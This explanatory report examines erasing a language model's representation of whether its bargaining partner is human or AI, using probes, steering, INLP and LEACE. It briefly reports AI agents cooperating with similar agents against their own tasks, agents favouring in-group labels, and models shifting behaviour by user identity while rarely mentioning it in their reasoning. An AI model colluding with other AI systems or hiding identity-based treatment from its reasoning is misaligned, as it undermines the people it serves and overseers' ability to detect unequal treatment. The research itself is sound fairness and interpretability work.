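# Linear erasure of the human-or-AI partner distinction in language models

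## What partner-type erasure is meant to do

A language model that talks, trades or plays a game with another party can detect whether that party is a person or an AI system, and can behave differently as a result. Partner-type erasure is an attempt to prevent this by editing the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, so that they no longer carry the human-or-AI distinction, while leaving everything else alone. The two main tools are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly finds and removes a direction that separates human from AI partners, and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which erases the distinction with a single formula. Most of the difficulty comes from applying these linear tools to a nonlinear model.

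### A bargaining case

An agent built on a language model might have to divide 10 units with a partner in the Nash demand game. Each player demands a share without seeing the other's demand. If the demands total 10 or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) analyzes a version in which each player can demand 3, 5 or 7. The Nash equilibria are 5 against 5, 3 against 7, and 7 against 3, because in each case neither player can gain by changing only its own demand. The rules don't determine which equilibrium the players reach, so a player's best demand depends on what it expects its partner to demand.

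Suppose the agent asks for 5 when the prompt describes the partner as a human, and for 7 when the prompt describes the same partner as an AI. Different expectations alone can produce this. For example, if the agent expects a human to demand 5 eight times in ten, and 3 and 7 once each, asking for 5 earns 4.5 units on average and asking for 7 earns 0.7. If it expects an AI to demand 3 eight times in ten, and 5 and 7 once each, asking for 5 still earns 4.5 but asking for 7 earns 5.6, so it asks for 7. The AI partner then gets 3 if it demands 3 as expected, but if it demands 5, neither gets anything.

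The case is made up, but language models have played this game in experiments. Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In Nash demand games, Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent of the total, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. These figures compare developers and don't measure the effect of a partner label.

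### Why want the decision not to depend on it

The obvious worry is that a model will treat human and AI partners unequally. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people bargained over 12 points in groups of three. Every player was human, but opponents saw some of them labelled as AI. In groups with both labels, the "AI" players earned about 18% less per round. The gap was £0.160 a round when the instructions described the AI as autonomous and £0.148 when they described it as acting for a human, so a person who sends an AI to bargain may well earn less as a result. The experiment tested people rather than models, but language models learn from what people write, and an agent that had learned the same habit would disadvantage whomever its AI partner represents.

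An unequal convention also does not need any real difference between the groups. Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, recounts a simulation by Axtell, Epstein and Young in which agents play the demand game, remember their opponents' recent demands, and mostly choose the best reply to that record. When the agents carry arbitrary red or blue tags and keep a separate record for each tag, some runs end with one colour always demanding 70 per cent from the other, which always demands 30. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from models of social norms: the need to coordinate can sustain discrimination without any belief that one group is less able. If agents could not condition on the tag, this kind of convention could not form.

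Language-model agents respond to arbitrary group labels, though perhaps less than early experiments suggested. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), the label effect fell from a median of about 6 points to about 2 when the deciding agent could keep points for itself. Agents can also keep points for themselves in the demand game, so the jump from 5 to 7 may be somewhat large.

The opposite worry is that AI agents will treat each other too well. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) cites recent security incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated with similar agents, often in ways that lowered an instance's chance of completing its own task. An agent that cannot tell whether its partner is an AI or a human has one less basis for favoring AI partners.

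Still, partner type is sometimes a good reason for an agent to decide differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) stresses that two agents may run on the same underlying model, in which case it is a mistake to treat their decisions as independent. If an agent plays the demand game against a copy of itself and both will name the same number, then asking for 3 earns 3, asking for 5 earns 5 and asking for 7 earns nothing, so the agent should ask for 5. An eraser that hid the fact that the partner is a copy would remove the agent's best argument for the fair split. Whether to erase partner type therefore depends on the decision the agent is making.

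### Why deleting the label may not be enough

A simple remedy is to delete the words "an AI" from the prompt. This may be enough if the partner sends only a number and the game lasts one round. But most bargaining involves messages, and the way a partner writes is also a sign of what it is. Deletion removes label cues (statements of what the partner is) but leaves text cues (signs of it in what the partner writes).

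Text can carry strong cues about whether its writer is a human or an AI. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cites earlier classifiers that separated AI from human writing with 81% to 98% accuracy on stylistic features. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes work in which human and AI creative texts fell into distinct clusters even when the models were imitating particular authors. These results come from purpose-built statistical tools, so they show that the signal is present in text but not that a bargaining agent uses it. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) comes closer to testing that, since one model chats with another and has to guess its identity after each turn without asking what it is.

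Deleting the label isn't always an option, because the agent may need it for another purpose, such as choosing between a plain-English explanation and a structured data file.

### What is inside the model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each activation has 5,120 entries in Llama-2-13B-Chat, the model that Princeton psychologist Rachel Metzgar studied in a set of unpublished slides (Metzgar, in *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*).

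Each layer has two parts. The attention sub-layer moves information between tokens: it lets the token at which the agent is about to name its demand draw on the token "AI" several hundred words earlier. The MLP sub-layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on one token at a time and applies a nonlinear function along the way. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns a token's activation h into a new one in two steps:

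h′ = h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The plus signs mean that each sub-layer reads the vector and adds to it rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Information that an early layer adds can stay available for many layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, which here is "5" or "7".

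One common view, the linear representation hypothesis, is that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. A candidate direction for partner type is the difference between the average activations from conversations with human partners and the average from conversations with AI partners. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), the formal version of the hypothesis connects measuring a concept along a direction with steering a model by shifting its activations along that direction.

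The tool for reading partner type from a model's activations is the linear probe, a simple classifier. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses the standard form, in which the probability of a label is σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation, w is a learned list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For partner type, the output would be the probability that the partner is an AI. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for truth. Bürger and colleagues gave true and false statements to small models such as Llama-3-8B, trained a linear classifier on the activations, and found that the middle layers predicted truth best.

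A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty did badly, which suggested that the network stored the board nonlinearly. But linear probes worked when researchers tested whether the square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the board had been linearly encoded all along. Someone probing for "human or AI" could make a similar mistake if the model instead tracks "like me or unlike me".

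A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) notes that testing for use requires changing the representation and seeing whether performance changes. Probing and intervention can give different results. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model, one layer at a time. Erasure damaged its word predictions most at layer 11, although linear probes detected parts of speech best at earlier layers.

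### From cue to decision

A cue, either a label or a manner of writing, enters the model as tokens, which early layers turn into an internal representation of partner type. The eraser edits that representation at a chosen layer and token. Later layers compute on the edited activations and produce a decision, here a demand for 3, 5 or 7.

Each link can fail. The cue may not produce the intended representation. Perrault and Wilder warn that a model told about its counterpart may ignore the description or draw extra conclusions from it. The eraser may remove only part of the representation. Later layers may rebuild what was removed, or attention may copy it from an unedited token. Finally, the decision may not depend on partner type, in which case even a perfect eraser would not change it.

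### Three meanings of success

People who say that an eraser "worked" may mean that a probe can no longer detect the partner type, that the model cannot use that information, or that the model's decisions no longer vary with it. These results are easy to confuse but quite different.

Probe failure is the weakest goal of erasure. It means that a new linear probe trained on the edited activations does no better than always guessing the more common partner type. LEACE guarantees this property, called linear guardedness, on the distribution it is fitted to. Other methods may not achieve even this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to erase information about whether a model's answer was correct. After 32 rounds of INLP, probes on three of the five models still scored between 0.72 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

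Saying that the model cannot use the information is a much stronger claim. Belrose and colleagues reason that if no classifier in some family can beat a constant guess, the model can't use the concept either, "at least if" the family "is expressive enough relative to" the model. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Linear classifiers have limited expressiveness, while a transformer's later layers contain many nonlinear functions, so an MLP one layer later can easily recover the distinction even when a linear probe performs at chance.

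The owner of a bargaining agent cares about invariance, which means that, given the same instructions, messages and offers, the probabilities of asking for 3, 5 and 7 are the same whether the partner is a human or an AI. The agent is invariant if nothing that reaches its later layers differs with partner type in that situation, but it can also be invariant without meeting this condition. An agent that asks everyone for 5 is invariant however clearly it represents its partner's type, and so is one that asks everyone for 7, even though that is unfair. An agent so badly damaged that it names numbers at random is also invariant. Belrose and colleagues warn that applying INLP at multiple layers makes a transformer's output collapse into gibberish, so a test of invariance has to check that the agent can still bargain.

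The same paper shows that a predictor's behaviour can still vary with an attribute after probes can no longer detect it. Belrose and colleagues took short biographies, erased gender from BERT's representation of them, and used the result to predict each person's profession. Classifiers could no longer recover gender better than chance, but the typical gap between women and men in how often the predictor correctly identified members of a profession only fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the predictor on the edited data, the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average man and the average woman over the whole dataset, while the average male nurse and the average female nurse can remain different. A partner-type eraser could fail in the same way if human and AI partners matched on average but still differed in particular situations, such as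 after a rejected offer.

### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have applied INLP or LEACE to partner type, so the case for or against doing so has to rest on related work. Metzgar studied partner type in Llama-2-13B-Chat and found that partner labels change the model's language, as does adding a partner direction to its activations, but adding a direction is a different operation from erasing one. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses the relevant procedure, comparing a model's predictions before and after LEACE, but applies it to concepts from a disease-detection task. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) applies LEACE to political inclination, and *MANCE* (2026) compares INLP, LEACE and newer erasers on safety labels and face attributes.

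How far such results apply to partner type is a matter of judgement. Parts of speech occur throughout text and are tied to nearly every prediction a model makes, whereas partner type is a narrower concept that an agent may infer gradually over a conversation. Belrose and colleagues asked for experiments that erase concepts much narrower than part of speech and measure the effect on behaviour, as an experiment on the demand game would.

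## Evidence that language models represent partner type and act on it

Metzgar's unpublished slides contain the closest thing to direct evidence. The experiments cover only Llama-2-13B-Chat, a 2023 model, and measure how it talks rather than how it bargains. No other study appears to have read partner type from a model's activations, shifted it in either direction, and recorded what changed. The remaining evidence concerns related questions, such as whether a model encodes what kind of human it is talking to, or whether it plays a game differently when the prompt describes the other player.

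### Metzgar's labelled conversations

Metzgar had copies of Llama-2 talk to each other. Fifty simulated participants each held 40 conversations of five turns. In the prompt, Metzgar told each participant that it believed it was speaking to a named partner, such as "Gregory (a human)" or "ChatGPT (an AI)". The partner was always another copy of Llama-2, so any systematic difference in the participant's language had to originate in the prompt.

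The label changed 17 of 23 language measures. With a "human" partner, the model asked more questions, talked more about mental states, and used more filler and more casual words such as "like". With an "AI" partner, it was more polite and more positive. In a second set of 2,000 conversations, the prompt gave "a human" or "an AI" as a code word for the session, and none of the 23 measures differed. So the words change the model's style only when they describe the partner.

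The control is imperfect because the code-word prompts contained no names, so some of the effect may come from the names "Gregory" and "ChatGPT" rather than the words in brackets. The 17 measures also overlap, because five of them count discourse markers (small conversational words such as "well" and "you know"). Four of these count separate categories, and the fifth is their total.

A companion paper, *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners*, repeats the design with GPT-3.5-turbo and also finds robust label effects, though not all are in the same direction as in Llama-2. Both projects also compare the models with people who talked to labelled partners, and in both, the models' label effects mostly differ from the people's. In Metzgar's study of 23 people, only 4 of the 23 measures differed by label. These results are some evidence against the simple idea that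 models inherit their treatment of AI partners from human habits.

To test whether Llama-2 encodes the partner label, Metzgar trained a linear probe at each of 41 layers, using the activation at the token where the participant is about to reply. Metzgar trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. They beat chance at every layer, with an average accuracy of 73.6% and a peak of 79.5% at layer 39. Probes for the code word averaged 51.7%, peaked at 55.0%, and did not reliably beat chance at any layer.

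Metzgar then used the probes to steer the model. At the 15 layers with the best probes, the edit was

h′ = h + N · y · w

where h is the activation at the final token, w is the probe's list of weights, y is +1 for "human" and −1 for "AI", and N sets the strength. Metzgar generated answers to 60 questions this way and compared the two directions on 21 measures, leaving out two ratings of the whole conversation. Thirteen differed. Of the 15 label effects that could have reappeared, 11 did, in the same direction.

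| Measure | Llama-2, label in prompt | Llama-2, steering | GPT-3.5-turbo, label in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | more with human | more with human | more with human |
| Interpersonal discourse markers | more with human | more with human | more with human |
| Mental-state language | more with human | more with human | more with human |
| Politeness | more with AI | no difference | more with human |
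| Positive sentiment | more with AI | no difference | more with AI |
| Word count | no difference | no difference | more with AI |

In Llama-2, the label changed both politeness and sentiment, but the probe direction changed neither, so those effects may not depend on that direction. If they don't, an eraser that removed only the probe direction could leave the model more polite to AI partners than to humans. The effect on politeness also has opposite signs in the two models, which is a good reason to test each model separately.

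The steering result is limited causal evidence. Metzgar chose N = 4 from six strengths based on how many measures moved and whether the text stayed coherent, so the count of 13 may be slightly inflated. The comparison also lacks a random direction of the same size, which would show how much any steering of that strength changes the model's style. Only removing the direction could show whether the model's different treatment of partners depends on it.

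### Partner type and concepts of mind

Metzgar's sample outputs include answers to a question about how to get a neighbour to be quieter. When steered towards "human", the model gave a rambling answer full of stage directions such as smiling and giggling. When steered towards "AI", it gave a numbered list much like its normal answer. The model may have been adapting to a human partner, or the steering may just have made it chattier.

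Metzgar tested what else the partner probe's direction contains by comparing it with directions for other concepts. Each concept had 40 prompts describing a human and 40 matching prompts describing an AI. In one pair for emotions, a human takes a deep breath to calm down and an AI runs a scheduled cooldown routine. Metzgar took the difference in activations between the two sets as the concept's direction and measured its overlap with the partner probe by cosine similarity (how nearly two directions point the same way).

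All ten mental concepts, including emotions, agency, intentions and attention, overlapped with the partner direction more than either of two controls did. One control contrasted human biology with AI equivalents, such as cell division with subroutine replication. The other contrasted round and angular shapes. The overlap for formality and helpfulness was statistically indistinguishable from that of the shapes control, and the overlap for expertise was indistinguishable from that of the biological control. Metzgar concludes that the direction encodes something specific about minds, especially attention, social cognition and cognitive processing.

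This counts against the chattiness explanation, though not decisively. The prompts for mental concepts compare "a human" with "an AI", while the prompts for formality compare, for instance, someone who sends several short messages with someone who sends one long message. Part of the extra overlap may therefore come from naming the two kinds of entity. Naming can't explain all of it, because the biological control names them too.

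If the overlap is real, erasing the partner direction could damage not only the human-or-AI distinction but also the model's reasoning about what its partner wants and expects, which a bargaining agent needs. Metzgar lists experiments that would destroy concepts of mind in the model and then test its conversation and social reasoning, but has not yet reported any.

### What the probe might be reading

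The probe's 79.5% accuracy in predicting the label could come from a representation of the partner that the model formed from the label and carried forward, or from differences in the model's own writing. Metzgar collected the activations after each conversation, when the transcript already held several turns written by the model, and what it wrote depended on the label. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting that the model had asked a lot of questions.

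The partner's messages are another candidate. The same model wrote them in both conditions, but a chatty participant is likely to get chatty replies, so the partner's style could differ between conditions too.

The code-word control can't settle this. Its transcripts contained no description of the partner, and because the code word had no effect on style, they contained no label-dependent writing either. The failure of the code-word probes rules out the explanation that a probe can pick up the words "a human" from anywhere in the prompt, but a probe could still be relying on the description of the partner or on label-dependent writing.

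Wording may account for some of the partner probes' accuracy. In another of Metzgar's experiments, the 41 layers are 40 transformer layers plus the embedding, which looks up a fixed vector for each token. If the partner probes use the same numbering, one of them beat chance at the embedding, before attention had brought in any information from the prompt. That is possible only if the tokens themselves differed between the two conditions. This evidence is weak, because the partner probes significantly outperformed the code-word probes only from layer 5 upwards.

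A cleaner experiment would vary the partner label independently of the transcript. It would take conversations the model held with a partner labeled "human", change the label in the prompt to "an AI", leave every message unchanged, and record the activation just before the model's next reply. Doing the reverse with AI-partner conversations would complete the four combinations of label and transcript. If the probe's output follows the label, the probe is detecting the model's representation of what the prompt stated; if it follows the transcript, the probe is detecting style. A simpler check is to probe the model before its first message, when there is no style to detect.

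### How much wording can explain

The same difficulty also affects better-known work. Metzgar's probing and steering methods follow *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether the same Llama-2 model represents a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 write 13,900 conversations with role-played users, and instructed the models to make each conversation reflect the assigned attribute. To read an attribute, they appended an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a probe on its last token. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

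Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer an ordinary request. These probes were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%, but better for steering. With 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 could tell which steered answer was meant for which kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases, against 80% to 93% for the more accurate probes. In one example, the model stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii after the edit marked the user as poor. To change a bargaining decision, it is therefore probably better to fit the eraser where the agent is about to decide than where a probe is most accurate.

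Chen and colleagues took the probes' high accuracies as evidence of an internal "user model". They noted that accuracy rose with depth, suggesting that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked this by training a classifier on n-grams (short runs of characters or words) from the conversations, without any language model. The classifier was 92% to 98% accurate. The accuracy of every probe trained on the unfinished sentence fell within the classifier's margin of error, and every probe trained on the user's message scored below the classifier's central estimate.

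Garg proposes to report how much a probe adds beyond such a baseline:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the label, and the ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. In Metzgar's experiment the ceiling is 100%, because the prompt states the label. The slides don't report how well the transcript's wording alone predicts it. If a classifier that read only the transcript, with the label hidden, were right 70% of the time, the best probe, at 79.5%, would recover (79.5 − 70) / (100 − 70), or about a third, of the gap between floor and ceiling. If the classifier were right 80% of the time, the probe would recover none of the gap.

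A high floor doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation. Garg concludes that Chen and colleagues' accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model, and the steering results don't depend on those accuracies. For erasure, it matters little whether the information began as wording, because an owner who wants equal treatment will want wording cues removed too. But the floor does matter for interpreting the direction, because an eraser fitted to conversations full of stereotypes may remove the stereotypes and leave the model's estimate of its partner intact.

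The evidence is weaker in real conversations than in role-played ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of conversations in which real users had reported their own demographics. Linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B slightly beat simple baselines in some later layers. When the data contained two equally common groups, the best F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) were around 70 out of 100. The topic of the conversation predicted the model's later advice much better than the user's demographics did. Significant gaps in recommended salary between the most different demographic groups averaged about $342, while individual conversations could move the recommendation by up to $20,000.

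Partner type may be easier to detect than age or education because human and AI writing differ so much, but topic can still confound a probe. If the AI partners in a training set mostly negotiate server contracts and the human partners mostly sell used furniture, a probe can score very well by distinguishing the two topics.

### Cues that nobody states

An eraser fitted to explicit labels might also remove partner type when the model has to infer it. The best evidence for this comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They trained probes on 2,500 synthetic messages in which users stated their gender, race and class, then applied the same probes to users who had mentioned only a name or an occupation. In Magistral 24B, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names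 with an AUC of 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen3 14B, the gender probe's outputs for occupations had a rank correlation of 0.866 with the actual share of women in each job.

Garg's criticism applies less strongly here because the words that revealed the answer in training are absent from the test. Garg recommends looking for this kind of transfer. For instance, a wording classifier trained to judge statements about which number is larger scored at chance (0.49) on Spanish–English translations, while published truth probes trained on the same statements scored 0.97.

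Each training message in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also mentions someone whose attributes differ from the user's, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probe has to learn who the user is and not merely which words appear. A partner-type probe would benefit from similar examples, because an AI agent bargaining for a person will often mention that person, and the probe could otherwise easily classify the agent as human.

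Inferred attributes can affect what models do even when stated ones appear not to, so a test that only states the attribute can miss the effect. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined over 98% of the time and asked for more context. But when its stored memories mentioned a sport associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male occupation in 82.7% of cases, compared with 62.5% for a sport associated with women.

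The evidence above does not concern AI partners. For the human-or-AI case, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* that a model's activations distinguish human from machine writing even when nobody tells the model which is which. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reading Wikipedia-style text, activations for the two kinds of writing overlapped in the first layer, but a linear boundary clearly separated them from layer 6 onwards. Probes needed only 10 to 100 examples to perform well. Directions learned from different datasets were closely aligned, and text that an AI had edited more heavily scored higher along them.

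This is encouraging for linear erasure, because it suggests that human and machine writing differ along a fairly stable direction that can be found with a small dataset. Quaremba and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones, and worse still as they became more complex. This doesn't show that linear erasure would leave nothing behind. A complex probe trained on 1,500 examples may overfit, and the results of a probe that can use an easy linear difference are weak evidence about what remains once that difference is gone. The same paper found that activations for machine text are more compressed and lie in fewer dimensions than those for human text, and a difference in spread can remain after an edit makes the two averages equal.

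This result does not show that a bargaining agent represents its partner's type, however. The model was reading passages, not talking to the people or models that wrote them, and its activations may distinguish two styles of prose without representing either writer as a partner. Extending the result to bargaining would require an experiment in which a direction learned from machine-written text predicts, or changes, how a model treats an unlabelled partner.

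A partner that is a copy of the model is a special case. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had models summarise news articles in one or two sentences. A linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations separated the model's summaries from those by BBC journalists with an AUC of 0.99, even when the input was only the summary, without the prompt. In that condition, the probability the model assigned to the text separated them no better than chance. But this comparison is between the model and humans, so it can't show that the activations distinguish a copy from another AI. The agent needs that distinction when deciding whether its partner will make the same choice.

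Models are much worse at recognising other AIs when they have to name the author themselves. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, models picked the author of a response from a list of model families. They were generally best at recognising their own family. On average, they were right 33.8% of the time when the author was released before their training cutoff and 14.9% of the time when it was released later. An agent's activations may therefore strongly indicate that its partner is an AI, even if the agent is poor at identifying which one.

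### Choosing data to fit an eraser

Both main erasers learn what to remove from labelled examples, so the examples determine which distinction they remove. Metzgar's conversations would be a poor choice for an agent that talks to real people. Every partner in them is a copy of Llama-2, so the text always indicates an AI, even in the half of cases labelled human. An eraser fitted to them might remove the effect of the word "human" but leave the difference between human and machine writing.

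For label cues, the best data are probably pairs with identical offers and messages that differ only in the label. Style then can't predict the label, so the wording floor (measured with the label hidden) falls to chance. For text cues, the data should include unlabeled messages from real humans and several different AI systems, with matched topics and offers. Using several systems matters because wording patterns learned from one may not carry over to another. When Garg trained the n-gram classifier on GPT-3.5's role-plays and tested it on Llama-2's, its accuracy fell from 92–98% to 76–90%.

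If the label direction and the text direction are nearly the same, one eraser may handle both. Otherwise, the developer has to erase both. A quick test is to fit the eraser on label pairs and then train a fresh probe on unlabelled human and AI messages. If that probe still works, the agent has lost the label but can still tell from the text whether its partner is human or AI.

### Whether decisions change with the partner

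A model that talks differently to AI partners may not bargain differently with them. The most direct way to find out is to change only the phrase that describes the other players in a game. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) does this with a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. One version of the prompt describes the opponents as humans and another as "other AI models". If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all choose 0, so a higher guess against humans suggests that the model expects them to reason less carefully. The same kind of expectation could lead an agent to demand 7 from an AI and 5 from a human.

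The largest effects come from telling models how similar the other player is to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and sampled each decision ten times. Without mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

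Several models treat the score in their reasoning as the probability that the other player will make the same choice. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If the other player copies the model's choice with probability p and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better once p exceeds one third. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice whenever it doesn't copy, defecting earns p + 5(1 − p) on average, and p has to exceed about 0.71. Models given the same score can therefore reach different decisions because they make different assumptions about what the other player does when it doesn't copy.

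GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most (70% of the time) at a score of 80%, and its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose further. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when the prompt said that the similarity score was unavailable. An agent may therefore react to the suggestion that its partner resembles it without learning anything definite about the partner.

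These scores concern resemblance between agents, not the human-or-AI label, and one large experiment suggests that the label may matter less than models' reasoning about it implies. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them either for matching another player or for differing. When matching was rewarded, models playing against copies of themselves matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of humans. When differing was rewarded, they still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for humans. Ballestero and colleagues then told the models that the other player was an identical copy, or that it was "another person". The models wrote different things about the other player in each case, but on average their success rates hardly changed.

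Partner type may have made little difference because a model trying to match anyone will probably name a famous city. It could matter much more in the demand game. Some models may also have matched more often with a copy and others less, which an average would conceal. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's reasoning about its partner as proof that the partner changed its decision.

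Results on cooperation outside games are also mixed. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, one model wrote explanations to help another solve maths problems, and the prompt either named the solver or called it "another agent". Naming the solver raised accuracy by up to 10% for weaker solvers and made almost no difference for stronger ones. Both prompts describe an AI, so the comparison measures the value of knowing which AI the partner is, not whether it is one. The result does show that treating partners differently can help them, so an eraser that removed the solver's identity along with its type could make the explanations worse.

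A model's decisions can also change with no mention of the partner in its reasoning, which is the opposite of the problem Ballestero and colleagues describe. In an August 2026 study with the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 different user identities through the coding tool Claude Code, ranging from ordinary Americans to famous AI researchers. They measured the models' behaviour on four tasks that had nothing to do with the user. For the famous researchers, Claude's stated confidence that it would follow through on its own choices fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. For Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, it fell by 5.0 points. Zhong and colleagues also tested 24 models from several companies. Stated confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant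 in 16.

The average shifts are small, and every identity in the study is human, so the study doesn't estimate how models would treat an AI partner. In the main experiment, the models' reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. If a bargaining agent mentions its partner's identity as rarely, its owner won't discover unequal treatment by reading its reasoning, and will have to compare the demands it makes of humans with those it makes of AIs.

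## Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP to remove gender and race from the vectors that text classifiers use. The evidence here comes from concepts like these and from mathematics that applies to any two classes.

### The algorithm

INLP starts with activations from one layer, each labelled with the partner's type, and repeats three steps:

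1. Train a linear probe to predict the label. Its weights w give the direction it uses to tell AI partners from human ones.
2. Remove that direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations. If it beats chance, go back to step 2 with the new weights. Otherwise, stop.

If w has length 1, the removal in step 2 is

x′ = x − (w·x)w = (I − wwᵀ)x

where x is the activation, I is the identity matrix, and w·x measures how far the activation extends along w. After the edit, w·x′ = 0, so the old probe gives every partner the same score. The activations for which w·x = 0 form the probe's nullspace, hence the name. The edit moves each activation to the nearest point in that space. The distance between two activations shrinks by no more than their difference along w, so two conversations that the probe scores equally stay exactly as far apart as before.

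Each new probe learns from activations that have no component along the earlier probes' directions, so its weights are orthogonal to theirs. The rounds therefore combine into a single matrix, P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ, which the developer computes once and applies to every later activation. Each round removes one dimension, so thirty-five rounds would leave 5,085 of the 5,120 dimensions in Llama-2-13B-Chat. Even this small loss could damage the model, depending on what the removed dimensions carried.

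The stopping rule must use data that the probe was not trained on. Metzgar trained on about 1,600 conversations, and a linear probe with 5,120 weights can usually fit any labelling of 1,600 examples, even a random one. The probe's accuracy on those conversations therefore doesn't show whether information about partner type remains. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, stopped when a probe's accuracy on separate data was within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common label.

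INLP can also leave much of the information in place when it is fitted on a small dataset. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tried to erase seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, from three instruction-tuned models. They fitted each eraser on 120 examples and tested fresh probes on new questions. After INLP removed 20 directions, the probes' average accuracy fell from 89.3% to 66.9%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. Removing 20 random directions left it at 89.1%, so INLP had found relevant directions but had not removed all of the relevant information.

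### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two entries, x₁ and x₂, and that human and AI partners are equally common. The average activation is (−1, 0) for humans and (1, 0) for AIs. Within each class, activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance

Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]

so x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 2, and the two tend to rise together.

Such data arise, for example, when x₁ = t + c and x₂ = c + v. Here t is −1 for a human and 1 for an AI, c is the length of the conversation so far, and v is the value of the partner's last offer, with c and v independent and both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. On its own, x₂ does not help predict partner type.

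A probe that reads only x₁ is right 84% of the time. It can do better by using x₂ to cancel part of the noise from c. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means:

Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]](2, 0) = (4, −2)

The probe uses the direction (2, −1), so it computes 2x₁ − x₂ = 2t + c − v. It is right 92% of the time.

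INLP now removes the direction (2, −1), which projects every activation onto the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). The human mean moves to (−0.2, −0.4) and the AI mean to (0.2, 0.4), each about 0.45 from the origin. A new probe still identifies the partner's type correctly 61% of the time, so INLP runs a second round. Only one dimension is left, and removing it sends every activation to (0, 0), which erases the last offer along with the partner's type.

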